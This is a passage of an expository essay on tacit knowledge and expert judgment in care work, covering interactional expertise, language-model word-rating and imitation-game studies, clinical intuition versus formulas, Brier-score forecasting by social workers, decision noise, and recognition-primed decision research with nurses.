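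The second game also showed how interactional expertise becomes outdated. When asked why anyone would build a detector underground, Collins answered that it would avoid the changing gravitational pull of moving air, and he thought the physicists had got the question wrong. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. A language model's knowledge becomes outdated in the same way unless someone supplies newer documents.

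### What people blind from birth know about colour

Colour is a hard test for learning through language, because people can't touch, smell or hear it. Even so, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and they can reason about what gives things their colours. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of manufactured things whose colour has no function. One would expect this if the knowledge came from talk, since people have more reason to mention a stop sign's colour than a particular mug's.

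People born blind also know a good deal about seeing. In *Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing*, 18 people blind from birth and 18 sighted people judged what an observer could tell about another person. Both groups thought hair colour would be easier to make out than eye colour, and that a long look from nearby would reveal more than a brief one. The blind participants' judgments about vision varied more.

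*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which blind and sighted participants all judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. The blind participants were not necessarily wrong, since a dairy cow outweighs most bears. In another experiment, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but they had no reason to organise food by colour and didn't use it when the researchers asked them to sort the same foods into groups.

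A language model could have the same trouble with the signs of delirium when it reads a cheerful note about a quiet morning.

### How language models rate words

Psychologists have asked ordinary people to rate thousands of words. For "flower", for example, people rate how exciting they find the idea and how much they experience a flower by smell or through movements of the torso. Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to four models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, for about 4,400 words. Because people's ratings differ, the researchers compared how closely each model agreed with individual people to how closely those people agreed with each other.

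On general qualities such as emotional arousal, how large a thing seems and how easy it is to picture, the models were at least as human-like as another person in 16 of 28 comparisons. This fell to 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily movement, and all six of those successes came from GPT-4. The models also grouped words by movement quite differently from people. So the models learned a lot from language about how people feel about things, but much less about what it is like to handle them.

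GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images, and their visual ratings were closer to people's than those of models trained only on text. Their touch ratings were closer too, perhaps because how a thing looks gives some idea of how it feels. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on images.

These models are now old, and newer ones do better when asked directly. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One experiment compared models with human ratings of 751 nouns on 14 qualities, including colour, touch, and taste and smell. The best model's correlation with people was only about 0.1 lower than people's correlation with one another. Larger models did better.

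The other experiments didn't tell the models which qualities to consider. In one, researchers asked models for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four kinds (the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and word association) and checked whether models and people gave the same kinds of answer for the same words. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, no model scored above 0.38, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Models gave far more word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and inner states less. Larger models were not reliably better, and neither rewording the instructions nor training on images closed the gap.

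A model can therefore judge quite well how strongly a word is associated with emotion and still not mention emotion unless prompted. Listing what comes to mind for "justice" is very different from looking after Mrs Hale, and a model told to watch for distress might do much better. Of these experiments, though, free listing is the most like noticing, because the model has to bring up the relevant thing itself.

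### Language models in the imitation game

In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) had rock climbers question a fellow climber and ChatGPT-4 on whatever they thought would expose the machine. The model passed in several areas of climbing talk, and its slang and facts were good, but it was unconvincing about bodily experience, including fear. The study was a pilot, and the model is now well out of date.

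A newer model did better on a broader subject. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a game in Finnish. They predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail, partly because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 assessments during the game, and only 2 of those were correct. Language misled the judges because the model was better at slang than they expected, whereas in games between people, odd language has been the best way to catch an impostor.

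In fourteen assessments, judges relied on signs that the player had a body and was in a particular place, and they were right half the time. Newer models may have learned to talk convincingly about bodily experience. The result could equally be due to the small sample, or to climbers knowing better questions to ask about climbing than Finns do about being in Finland.

Care work is more like climbing than like being Finnish, because it involves skills most people lack. In a good imitation game, experienced carers would question a colleague and a model about, for example, how a person's weight shifts just before they fall. Arsal and colleagues mention that researchers have used imitation games to study how well health professionals understand their patients' experiences. A model could take the professional's place, with patients as the judges.

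A study in gravitational-wave physics hints at where specialists might find a model's mistakes. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), two physicists gave ChatGPT 5.1 mostly between 7 and 9 out of 10 for its answers to basic questions about the subject. The researchers also asked several models to write up a supposed discovery, in which the LIGO detector had picked up a black hole of 1,000 solar masses circling a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two models objected that neutron stars can't be that heavy, and none pointed out that LIGO could not have detected the pair because the signal's frequency would be too low. The test had no human comparison, and the researchers asked the models to write up the discovery, not to check it. But requests in care often take the same form. An office might ask a model to write up Mrs Hale's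 morning as "another urine infection", and the useful reply would be to ask how anyone knows she has one.

Access to experts' conversations may help models. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), models described the knowledge that experts left unstated in such conversations. These descriptions improved later answers more than the experts' own statements of what they knew, and they also helped novices learn. Compared with advice that wasn't specific to the field, they mainly made answers more useful, with a smaller effect on how caring the answers were. The result supports Collins and Evans's view that talk contains much of a practice, including parts the speakers couldn't list.

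### From talk to the bedside

A judge who asks a question, like the writer of a case, tells the player what to think about, so even a perfect score in a carers' imitation game would not show whether the player would notice a change at the bedside. The sighted people who pretended to be blind knew to listen for turning cars, but they might still have missed one.

A poor score would be hard to interpret too. A care assistant who spots every infection on the corridor might explain how by saying that the residents "just look a bit off", and score lower than a model that produces a fluent account of the early signs of delirium. To test whether the model would notice anything, a researcher could give it an unedited recording of several ordinary mornings with Mrs Hale, then the morning when the radio was off, and ask only for the usual visit note.

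## Research on whether experience makes practitioners' judgments more accurate

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether experience makes judgment more accurate. They have found that it helps a great deal in some kinds of work and hardly at all in others, and care work includes both kinds. Where experience does improve accuracy, a language model that lacks it starts at a disadvantage and has to match the judgment of experienced practitioners.

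### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were impressively good. They expected to disagree when they began working together, but by the time they published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* several years later, in 2009, they agreed about most things.

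Both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. Something in the situation acts as a cue, the cue calls up a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. Kahneman and Klein conclude that an intuition is skilled only under two conditions:

1. The situation offers valid cues, meaning features with a stable relationship to what happens next or to what different actions would lead to.
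2. The person has had a proper chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

Valid cues can still leave a lot of uncertainty. Good poker players lose many hands, but their choices win them money over time. Misleading feedback does more damage, because people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with misleading feedback "wicked".

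A ward nurse's work meets both conditions much of the time. Worsening infections produce similar changes in many patients, and a blood result or an emergency call soon shows the nurse whether a worry was justified. But the same nurse may be poor at guessing how a patient will cope at home after discharge, because nobody reports back. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. A 1992 review by James Shanteau listed nurses both among the professions whose experts perform well and among those whose experts don't.

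Psychotherapists also get quick feedback on part of their work, since a client's face may show within seconds that a remark has hurt. They learn much less about whether clients are well a year later, and a client who stops coming may have recovered or given up. Kahneman thinks good feedback about the short term makes such professionals overconfident about the long term.

Of the three, a child protection worker is in the worst position to learn from experience. Harm to children mostly happens out of sight, and its effects may take years to appear. A worker who has a child removed never sees what would have happened if the child had stayed. The worker's judgment also affects the outcome. Wilkins and Meindl (2022) point out in *Can Child Protection Social Workers Forecast Future Actions, Events and Outcomes?* that someone who expects domestic abuse will try to prevent it, and success will make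 the forecast look wrong. Valid cues may well exist in this work, but experience is a poor way to find out which they are.

People can't tell whether an intuition is skilled by how it feels. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt certain about each new candidate. However, *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, which combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians, found a small link between how sure they were and how often they were right. Kahneman and Klein think it is safer to judge an intuition by how predictable the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn it than by confidence. By that test, Dina's sense that Mrs Hale isn't herself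 deserves some trust, because she has seen many ordinary mornings to compare it with. Her sense of what is wrong deserves less, unless somebody usually tells her the diagnosis.

### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as who would do well academically and which patients would relapse. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

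Later research has mostly supported Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average. According to Kahneman and Klein, formulas did better in 63 of the studies, clinicians did better in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. Some of the formulas' largest advantages were in diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts and the length of psychiatric hospital stays.

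Kahneman and Klein know of no study in this tradition in which clinicians missed a strong cue that the formula used, and they don't conclude that clinicians are incompetent. Formulas do better when cues are weak, because people have trouble detecting weak cues and weigh them inconsistently. Formulas can also do better when a task is highly predictable, because people's attention sometimes lapses.

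The psychologist L. R. Goldberg showed in 1970 that inconsistency makes clinicians' judgments less accurate. He asked 29 clinicians to judge, from the personality-test profiles of 861 patients with known diagnoses, whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's judgments from the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians whose judgments they were fitted to. Each equation was based only on its clinician's judgments, but it always gave the same answer for the same profile.

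This result is encouraging for language models, which also learn from people's judgments and writing. It shows that an imitator can be more accurate than the people it imitates if some of their mistakes are random. It would still copy mistakes that most of them share, such as blaming all confusion on urine infections. A language model may also answer the same question differently each time, which would reduce the benefit.

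Kahneman and Klein list five requirements for using a formula: confidence in the choice of variables, a measurable result, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change. The question of whether Dina should ring the daughter has no measurable result, so a formula cannot be built to answer it, and a language model cannot be trained on checked answers to it.

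The studies comparing people with formulas also begin after someone has noticed details such as the silent radio, as written cases do. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the comparison as one between two ways of combining data about a person, and those data can include an interviewer's ratings. The studies therefore show only that people are often worse than formulas at combining data, which is one part of interpreting.

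Meehl himself thought that people should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. Practical judgment may consist largely of noticing such exceptions, but in the studies that Meehl reviewed, clinicians' extra information seldom made them more accurate than the formulas. They may have seen exceptions where there were none, or the case files may have contained few of the unusual details that a practitioner notices in person.

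### Whether practitioners improve with the years

Even if formulas beat clinicians, experienced clinicians might still beat beginners. Spengler, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, combined 75 studies that compared the accuracy of 4,607 clinicians with their clinical or educational experience. The clinicians judged matters such as diagnosis, prognosis and treatment. The effect of experience was d = 0.12, where

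d = (average accuracy of the more experienced − average accuracy of the less experienced) / standard deviation

If accuracy follows a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group would be more accurate than one from the less experienced group about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if experience had no effect. Spengler and colleagues describe the gain as almost 13 percent, which is about how much larger 53 is than 47.

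The effect was small but reliable, so clinicians do learn something from experience. It is an average over tasks in mental health, where feedback is often poor. Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply a small effect there, and perhaps a much larger one for a nurse who watches patients deteriorate and recover every week.

*Systematic review*, a paper on clinical experience and the quality of health care, concluded that doctors with more years in practice may be at risk of giving poorer care. It found only one study in which they did better on every outcome. But these doctors also trained longest ago. They may have become better at reading patients while their knowledge of treatments went out of date, much as Collins's knowledge of gravitational-wave detectors did.

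To separate experience from other differences between people, researchers need to follow the same practitioners over time. *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) followed 170 therapists, who treated 6,591 patients, for nearly five years on average and almost eighteen years in one case. As therapists gained experience, their patients improved very slightly less on average, though some therapists did get better and fewer patients dropped out early. *Does practice really make perfect?* (Germer, Weyrich and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study and found largely no association between experience and results.

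These studies measured whether patients got better, which depends on much more than the therapist's judgment. A therapist could become a more accurate judge of people without having better treatments to offer them. Still, the result is what Kahneman and Klein's second condition implies for people who seldom learn how their patients fared, though few therapists would have predicted it. Therapists did seem to improve over time at an agency with a clearer feedback system.

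### The Brier score

Forecasts test judgment more directly, because the outcome eventually becomes known. Suppose the office asks Dina what will happen after Mrs Hale's bad morning. Dina gives a 12 percent chance of a hospital admission, 60 percent for treatment at home, 2 percent for a move to a care home and 26 percent for none of these. The GP treats Mrs Hale at home. Dina gave this outcome the highest chance, but a colleague who had given it 90 percent would deserve more credit.

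The usual measure is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who worked on rain forecasts for the US Weather Bureau. For each possible outcome, take the forecast probability f and subtract o, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Then square the differences and add them up:

Brier score = Σ (f − o)²

Dina's score is

(0.12 − 0)² + (0.60 − 1)² + (0.02 − 0)² + (0.26 − 0)² = 0.0144 + 0.16 + 0.0004 + 0.0676 ≈ 0.24

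A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in something that doesn't happen scores 2. A forecast that gives every outcome the same probability scores 0.75 when there are four possible outcomes and 0.5 when there are two. Scores are therefore comparable only between questions with the same number of outcomes. For yes-or-no questions, some researchers count only one of the two outcomes, which halves every score.

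The score rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the average score over many such events is

2[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²]

This is lowest when p = q, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. But even then the score is 2q(1 − q), not zero. For events with even odds, the best possible forecaster scores 0.5, the same as someone guessing. For events that happen one time in ten, anyone who knows that rate can score 0.18 without looking at the case. A forecaster's score may therefore reflect how hard the questions were as well as the forecaster's skill.

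### Social workers' forecasts

In *Can Social Workers Forecast Future Actions, Events, and Outcomes?*, Meindl and Wilkins (2025) of Cardiff University gave social workers and social work students short written cases based on real referrals to one English council. Participants estimated the chance of various later events, and the researchers checked these estimates against the case files. The 63 people who completed two surveys, six to eight months apart, had an average Brier score of 0.47, 6 percent better than an even guess. Individual scores ranged from 0.22, which is very good, to 0.88, which is much worse than guessing.

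Skill probably explained some of the difference in accuracy between people. Of the 39 who beat chance in the first survey, 28 did so again in the second, but so did 13 of the 24 who had failed the first time. Age, qualifications, job and years of experience didn't significantly predict accuracy, though with 63 people the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

Social workers might make better forecasts about families they know than about strangers described in a few lines. Wilkins and Meindl (2022) met regularly for eight months with two London social workers who were working with five families. The workers wrote their own questions and made 249 forecasts. The one who had qualified in 2016 scored 0.44, and the newly qualified one scored 0.53, slightly worse than guessing.

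This may not be a benefit of experience, because the two workers had different families. The more experienced worker had the two families that proved easiest to forecast, and in both cases the decision to remove the children permanently had already been made. That worker's forecasts for the third family were worse than chance. Tanner's review found that sound nursing judgment rests partly on knowing the patient. The two social workers' results don't clearly show that knowing a family helps with forecasting, but two workers are too few to settle the question.

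The largest of the Cardiff studies, *Can Social Workers Estimate the Likelihood of Future Actions and Events?* (Wilkins and Meindl, 2023), analysed 21,193 forecasts by 581 child and family social workers and shows what kind of mistakes they make. The forecasts were about twelve referrals, and the questions included whether the child would come into care and whether the council would hold a strategy meeting. Researchers later compared these social workers with ChatGPT.

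| Chance the social worker gave | Number of forecasts | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19% | 6,849 | 13% |
| 20–39% | 2,385 | 24% |
| 40–59% | 4,053 | 29% |
| 60–79% | 3,763 | 40% |
| 80–100% | 4,143 | 60% |

The social workers could tell more likely events from less likely ones, but they overestimated the chance of almost everything except what they thought very unlikely. Events they were certain would happen did so 65 percent of the time, and events they were certain wouldn't happen still occurred 9 percent of the time.

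The overall rate of the events in the table, about 31 percent, gives a harder standard than an even guess. Answering every question with that figure would give a Brier score of about 0.43. The social workers scored roughly 0.46, slightly worse, if each forecast is taken as the middle of its range. Replacing their answers with the percentages in the right-hand column would have lowered their score to about 0.37. Those percentages were known only afterwards, and twelve referrals are a small base, so the gain in practice would be smaller. Still, the improvement suggests that these social workers knew useful things about the cases and lost the benefit by exaggerating.

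Wilkins and Meindl think the social workers may have learned to exaggerate. The public and the press attack social workers for missing abuse, but much less often for investigating a family without good reason, so a high estimate is safer for the social worker. Brier's weather forecasters, however, also overestimated. When they put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained half the time. The social workers may also have been unaware how readily this council held strategy meetings. They could also have been less accurate in a survey than they are at work, where they can ask questions and talk to colleagues.

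### Noise

Researchers can learn something about accuracy even when nobody knows the right answer. If two social workers read the same file and one calls the child safe while the other calls the child neglected, they can't both be right. Unwanted variation of this kind is noise. It differs from bias, which is how far the average judgment is from the truth, and the two add up to the total error:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

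Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgments. Suppose three workers rate a home 3, 5 and 7 on a nine-point scale when the true figure is 4. Their squared errors are 1, 1 and 9, which average 3.67. The average rating is 5, so the bias squared is 1, and the noise squared is the remaining 2.67. Bringing the three ratings closer together around 5 would reduce the error even if nobody knew the true figure.

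Nordmo, Wilkins and Nordmo (2025), in *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision-making*, measured how much 49 Norwegian child welfare workers differed in their judgments of the same cases. Each worker read ten invented but realistic cases and rated the care the child was getting from 1 (severe neglect) to 9 (normal care). Their agreement was 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For some cases, the ratings were so spread out that they looked almost random.

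About a quarter of the variation was level noise, meaning that some workers are stricter than others about every case. The rest was mostly pattern noise, where a worker is stricter than colleagues about one family and more lenient about another. Managers can reduce level noise by showing workers how their ratings compare with their colleagues', though somebody then has to decide whether the strict or the lenient workers should change. Pattern noise is harder to reduce because it has no single cause.

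Six months later, the researchers tried a standard way to increase agreement. They gave 44 workers the same cases, but asked them to rate concerns such as drug use, violence and the parents' mental health separately, then averaged the ratings. Agreement rose only to 0.54, an increase small enough to be chance. The workers may have disagreed about how much drinking is worrying instead of about how good the care was.

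Noise can affect whether a family stays together. Nordmo and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which 62 percent of professionals who read the same case wanted to keep the family together and 38 percent wanted to separate it. In Norway, however, teams make the major decisions after reviewing the whole file. Averaging independent judgments cancels much of the noise, so a service can be more reliable than its individual workers. A language model that beats the average social worker working alone may therefore still do worse than a team.

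### Accuracy and the other standards

Many social workers would object that their job isn't to forecast events. Hood, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the quality of decision making and risk assessment in children's social care*, reviewed how researchers judge the quality of decisions about children. In Wilkins and Meindl's summary, they found five standards:

- accuracy: whether other knowledge, such as later events, bears the judgment out
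- consistency: whether different professionals decide similar cases in similar ways
- outcomes: what the decision does for the child's health and wellbeing
- practice: whether the worker followed sound principles and behaved ethically
- equity: whether people from different social groups get the same treatment.

A decision can be good by one standard and bad by another. An office that investigated every family would be perfectly consistent, but it would investigate many families unnecessarily. A social worker may correctly think that a father probably won't stop drinking, yet still be right to refer him for help, because he deserves the chance to prove the forecast wrong. Meindl and Wilkins give a similar example and say that decisions should never rest on forecasts alone.

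Accuracy still matters despite this objection. Wilkins and Meindl point out that a plan to send parents on a course depends on a forecast that the course will help, and that if such forecasts are usually wrong, the plan wastes the family's time, however respectfully the worker proposes it. The objection also doesn't show that experienced workers are better by the other standards. The therapist studies measured outcomes, and experience made little difference to those either.

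The objection is stronger against the way researchers measure accuracy. They can check whether a child came into care, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a child has suffered significant harm, which social workers must judge by law. So the Cardiff questions were often about what the council did next. In Britain, children in deprived families are more likely to face investigation, and some of that difference may be unfair. If so, a social worker or a language model could get a better Brier score by learning to predict the council's unfair decisions.

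## Field studies of nurses and social workers making decisions

Forecasts and agreement scores measure how good practitioners' judgments are. To learn how practitioners reach those judgments, researchers have interviewed them about real incidents and followed them at work. Much of this research belongs to naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in real settings under time pressure and uncertainty. Its interviewers try to put experts' unspoken knowledge into words, and a language model can learn from whatever they manage to write down.

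### The recognition-primed decision model

In the 1980s, Klein and two colleagues interviewed commanders of city fire crews about fires they had recently fought. According to Kahneman and Klein, they expected the commanders to compare just two options, but most had considered only one. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, recalls a firefighter who insisted that he never made decisions. When Klein asked why he had gone into a burning house instead of working from outside, he said he obviously had to, because attacking the fire from outside would have spread it deeper into the house. He had taken the building's structure and its distance from other houses into account without feeling that he had a choice.

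Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, explains such cases with the recognition-primed decision model:

1. The person recognises the situation as one of a familiar type.
2. Recognition brings four things with it: realistic goals, the cues that matter, expectations about what will happen next, and a typical action.
3. If events don't match the expectations, the person looks for more information and reconsiders what type of situation it is.
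4. If there is time, the person imagines carrying out the typical action here, to see whether anything would go wrong. Klein calls this mental simulation.
5. If the action would work, the person goes ahead. If it would nearly work, they change it. If it can't work, they imagine the next most typical action.

In an easy case, the person goes straight from recognising the situation to acting. Even in a hard one, they take the first option that is good enough and never compare options side by side. ShadowBox's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) condenses the steps into two loops, one for matching patterns and one for mental simulation.

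One of Klein's commanders arrived at a four-storey apartment building with a fire in the basement. He recognised a fire in a laundry chute and, since he had seen no smoke from outside, judged that it had just started. To put it out before it climbed, he sent crews with hoses to the first and second floors, expecting them to get above it in time. They reported that the fire had already passed them. The commander walked back to the front, saw smoke coming out under the roof, and recognised a different type of situation, in which the whole building was in danger. He stopped fighting the fire, began a search for residents and called for more crews. The side stairs, where everyone had been working, no longer mattered, and the front stairs became the main way out.

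Dina's morning follows the same pattern. When she opens Mrs Hale's door, she expects to hear the radio and a complaint about the bins. When she hears neither, she knows the visit isn't an ordinary one before she has any idea what kind it is.

Fire commanders could rarely name a particular past fire they had compared with the current one, though Klein had expected them to make such comparisons. Their experience had merged into a general sense of what was typical. Training also merges the cases a language model learns from, but those cases contain only what somebody recorded.

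Klein's group also counted how often people decided by recognition when they faced situations that were out of the ordinary:

| Group | Share of decisions made by recognition |
|---|---|
| City fire commanders, including trivial decisions | 80% |
| Expert fire commanders, non-routine decisions only | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, non-routine decisions only | 46% |
| Commanders at forest fires | 51% |
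| Tank platoon cadets in their first ten days of training | 42% |
| Design engineers with no time pressure | 60% |

The coders classed a decision as analysis if they saw any sign that the person had contrasted two options, so the true share of decisions made without comparing options may be higher. But most of the evidence is what people said about their own thinking. Klein admits he can't rule out that the commanders compared options unconsciously, but argues that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks they did. The percentages also don't measure how good the decisions were.

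Recognition can go badly wrong. Klein describes an Israeli general deciding what to do about a Libyan airliner that had strayed off course. The plane seemed about to land, then turned away to the west. The general tried to imagine why an innocent pilot would do that, couldn't, and concluded that the flight wasn't legitimate. It was a lost passenger plane, and more than a hundred people died when Israeli fighters brought it down. A social worker who can't think of an innocent explanation for a bruise could make the same kind of mistake. A language model might be good at suggesting explanations that a tired person hasn't thought of.

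Klein later reviewed 25 poor decisions and found that lack of experience was by far the most common cause. Some people had all the information they needed but explained each clue away. Dina could easily do the same by telling herself that Mrs Hale was slow because she had slept badly, held on to the furniture because she was tired, and left the tea because it was too milky.

### How a critical decision interview works

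A fire commander who thinks he never makes decisions can't give a useful answer to a general question about how he makes them. The critical decision method therefore takes a practitioner step by step through one real incident. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe the procedure:

1. The interviewer and the practitioner choose an incident, usually from the past three months, in which someone with less experience might have failed.
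2. The practitioner tells the story, and the interviewer interrupts as little as possible.
3. Together they draw up a timeline of what happened and what the practitioner knew at each point, often with a map.
4. The interviewer returns to each moment when the practitioner's view of the situation changed, and asks what they had noticed, what they expected and what they were trying to achieve.
5. At each point where someone could have acted differently, the interviewer asks what the other options were and why the practitioner didn't take them.

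Interviewers may also ask what information the practitioner wished they had, or what would have happened if they had done nothing. If an interviewer asked Dina how she can tell that a client is ill, she might mention confusion and a high temperature. If the interviewer instead took her back through the morning, she might remember hearing the fridge hum as she hung up her coat, and realise that she had started to worry before she saw Mrs Hale.

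The interviewer collects details of what the person saw and did, and the researchers then work out which cues probably mattered. The method therefore doesn't depend on people knowing why they made their decisions. Kahneman and Klein accept the psychological evidence that people often explain their own decisions wrongly.

The US Army paid for this research, partly because it hoped to improve training and computer systems. Klein and MacGregor agreed with Polanyi and Hubert Dreyfus that a catalogue of facts and rules leaves out much of what experts know. But they thought researchers could recover a good deal of it by asking careful questions about real events.

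### Infections in newborn babies

The best-known result comes from neonatal intensive care, where nurses look after premature and very sick babies. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993), in *Critical decision method*, studied nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. According to Kahneman and Klein, the nurses at first couldn't describe how they knew. When the researchers took them through particular incidents, a range of signs and patterns emerged. Some of these were not yet in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

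A machine that had read all the medical literature of the time would therefore have lacked some of what these nurses knew, and what it had read about adults might even have misled it. Yet this knowledge could be written down with only the help of a good interviewer. Crandall and Gamblian (1991) confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a course for new staff, which spread widely. Agreement between two groups of nurses is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the signs matched what happened to the babies.

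### Signs of bowel disease in newborn babies

In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) used the same method to study necrotising enterocolitis, an infection in which part of a baby's bowel dies and may burst. The disease killed 20 to 40 percent of babies who got it. Treatment has to start early, but almost every early sign also appears in babies who just have an immature gut.

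Militello interviewed nurses from three hospitals. Fourteen had worked in neonatal intensive care for an average of ten years, and their managers had named them as experts in assessing patients. The other five had an average of two years' experience in neonatal intensive care. Each nurse described a baby whom they had correctly suspected of having the disease. The interviewers then asked for a case in which the nurse had wrongly suspected it, and another in which the nurse had missed it or mistaken it for something else.

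The researchers divided the stories at each point where the nurse's view of the baby changed. This gave 117 shifts in assessment, or nearly four per story, and for each one they recorded the signs the nurse mentioned and how worried the nurse was. Two coders who checked a sample agreed well about the signs and the level of worry, but only moderately about what the nurses had done. From these records Militello sorted the signs into three groups:

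| Early signs in the gut | Signs of infection | Late signs in the gut |
|---|---|---|
| Swelling belly | Poor circulation | Discoloured belly |
| Feed left in the stomach | Change of colour | Hard or tender belly |
| Hidden blood in the stool | Change in activity | No bowel sounds |
| Visible loops of bowel | More pauses in breathing or slow heartbeats | Visible blood in the stool |
| Vomiting | Change in the need for oxygen | Dramatic change in any early gut sign |
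| | Unstable temperature | |
| | The look of the baby | |

The nurses combined the signs in a fairly regular way:

- With one or two early gut signs, an experienced nurse begins to suspect the disease, but worries only a little and watches for more.
- With two or more early gut signs and signs of infection as well, the nurse will usually tell a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that the team can stop feeding the baby and examine it.
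- With any late sign, the nurse calls the doctor at once.

The nursing textbooks of the time mostly listed the signs without separating early from late, and included little about signs outside the belly. So the nurses knew something important that the books did not contain, and Militello wrote it down in only a few pages. A language model can read those pages, and a programmer could turn the three rules into a few lines of code.

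A program that used the table would still need somebody to fill it in. Most of the entries are changes, so the nurse has to know what this baby was like yesterday. When experienced nurses saw a sign that was out of range, they searched the baby's chart for an innocent explanation before they treated it as a warning. The interviewers couldn't describe "the look of the baby" any further, and the phrase doesn't help anyone who hasn't seen a lot of babies.

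Militello was surprised to find that the two groups of nurses assessed babies in much the same way, and suggests that two years may be long enough to learn to spot the disease. If so, the experience that a language model lacks is less than a phrase like "decades at the bedside" implies, at least for this task. But five nurses is a very small sample, and the study compared how the groups talked about past cases, not how well they judged new ones, so nurses who described the same signs might still differ in how soon they would notice them.

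*From beginner to expert*, a 1992 study of critical care nurses, suggests otherwise. It combined group interviews with close observation and distinguished four levels of skill. Nurses at different levels noticed and felt responsible for different things. The two results are compatible if nurses learn most in their first two years, because Militello's less experienced group already had at least that much experience.

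Other nursing studies support Militello's finding that signs work in combination. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing* (Gazarian, 2012) reviewed eight studies that used the method, on subjects ranging from cardiac arrest to aggression in patients with brain injuries. In the studies of clinical situations, nurses looked for patterns of faint signs over time rather than relying on single cues, and they kept comparing the patient's present state with the earlier one. A language model can't make that comparison from today's note alone, but it could from a month of notes if they record the faint signs.

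### What nurses take from silence, relatives and colleagues

Recent studies add cues that charts have no place to record. Several of the Chinese obstetric nurses in *Uncovering the tacit* took silence as a warning. One patient usually chatted with her neighbour about childcare but one day said nothing and didn't respond when called. The nurse became alert, and the patient had an emotional breakdown that night. Another nurse noticed that a patient's lips were pale and tense, and tested for low blood sugar. A third became worried when a patient's husband, who was normally quiet, kept asking questions and peeked at his wife's chart. The nurse went to check on the patient at once and found her pale.

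Nobody could list in advance everything a husband might do that would be worth a second look. The nurse had to know what was normal for him, just as Dina has to know about the radio. A language model that read about his questions in a note might suggest checking on the patient, but a nurse who thought the questions worth writing down would probably have checked already.

When the same nurses were unsure about a suspicion, they often asked a more senior nurse or had somebody else assess the patient too. They also considered conditions on the ward. One nurse who was short of staff and had just received two high-risk patients made extra rounds, although nothing had happened to either patient yet.

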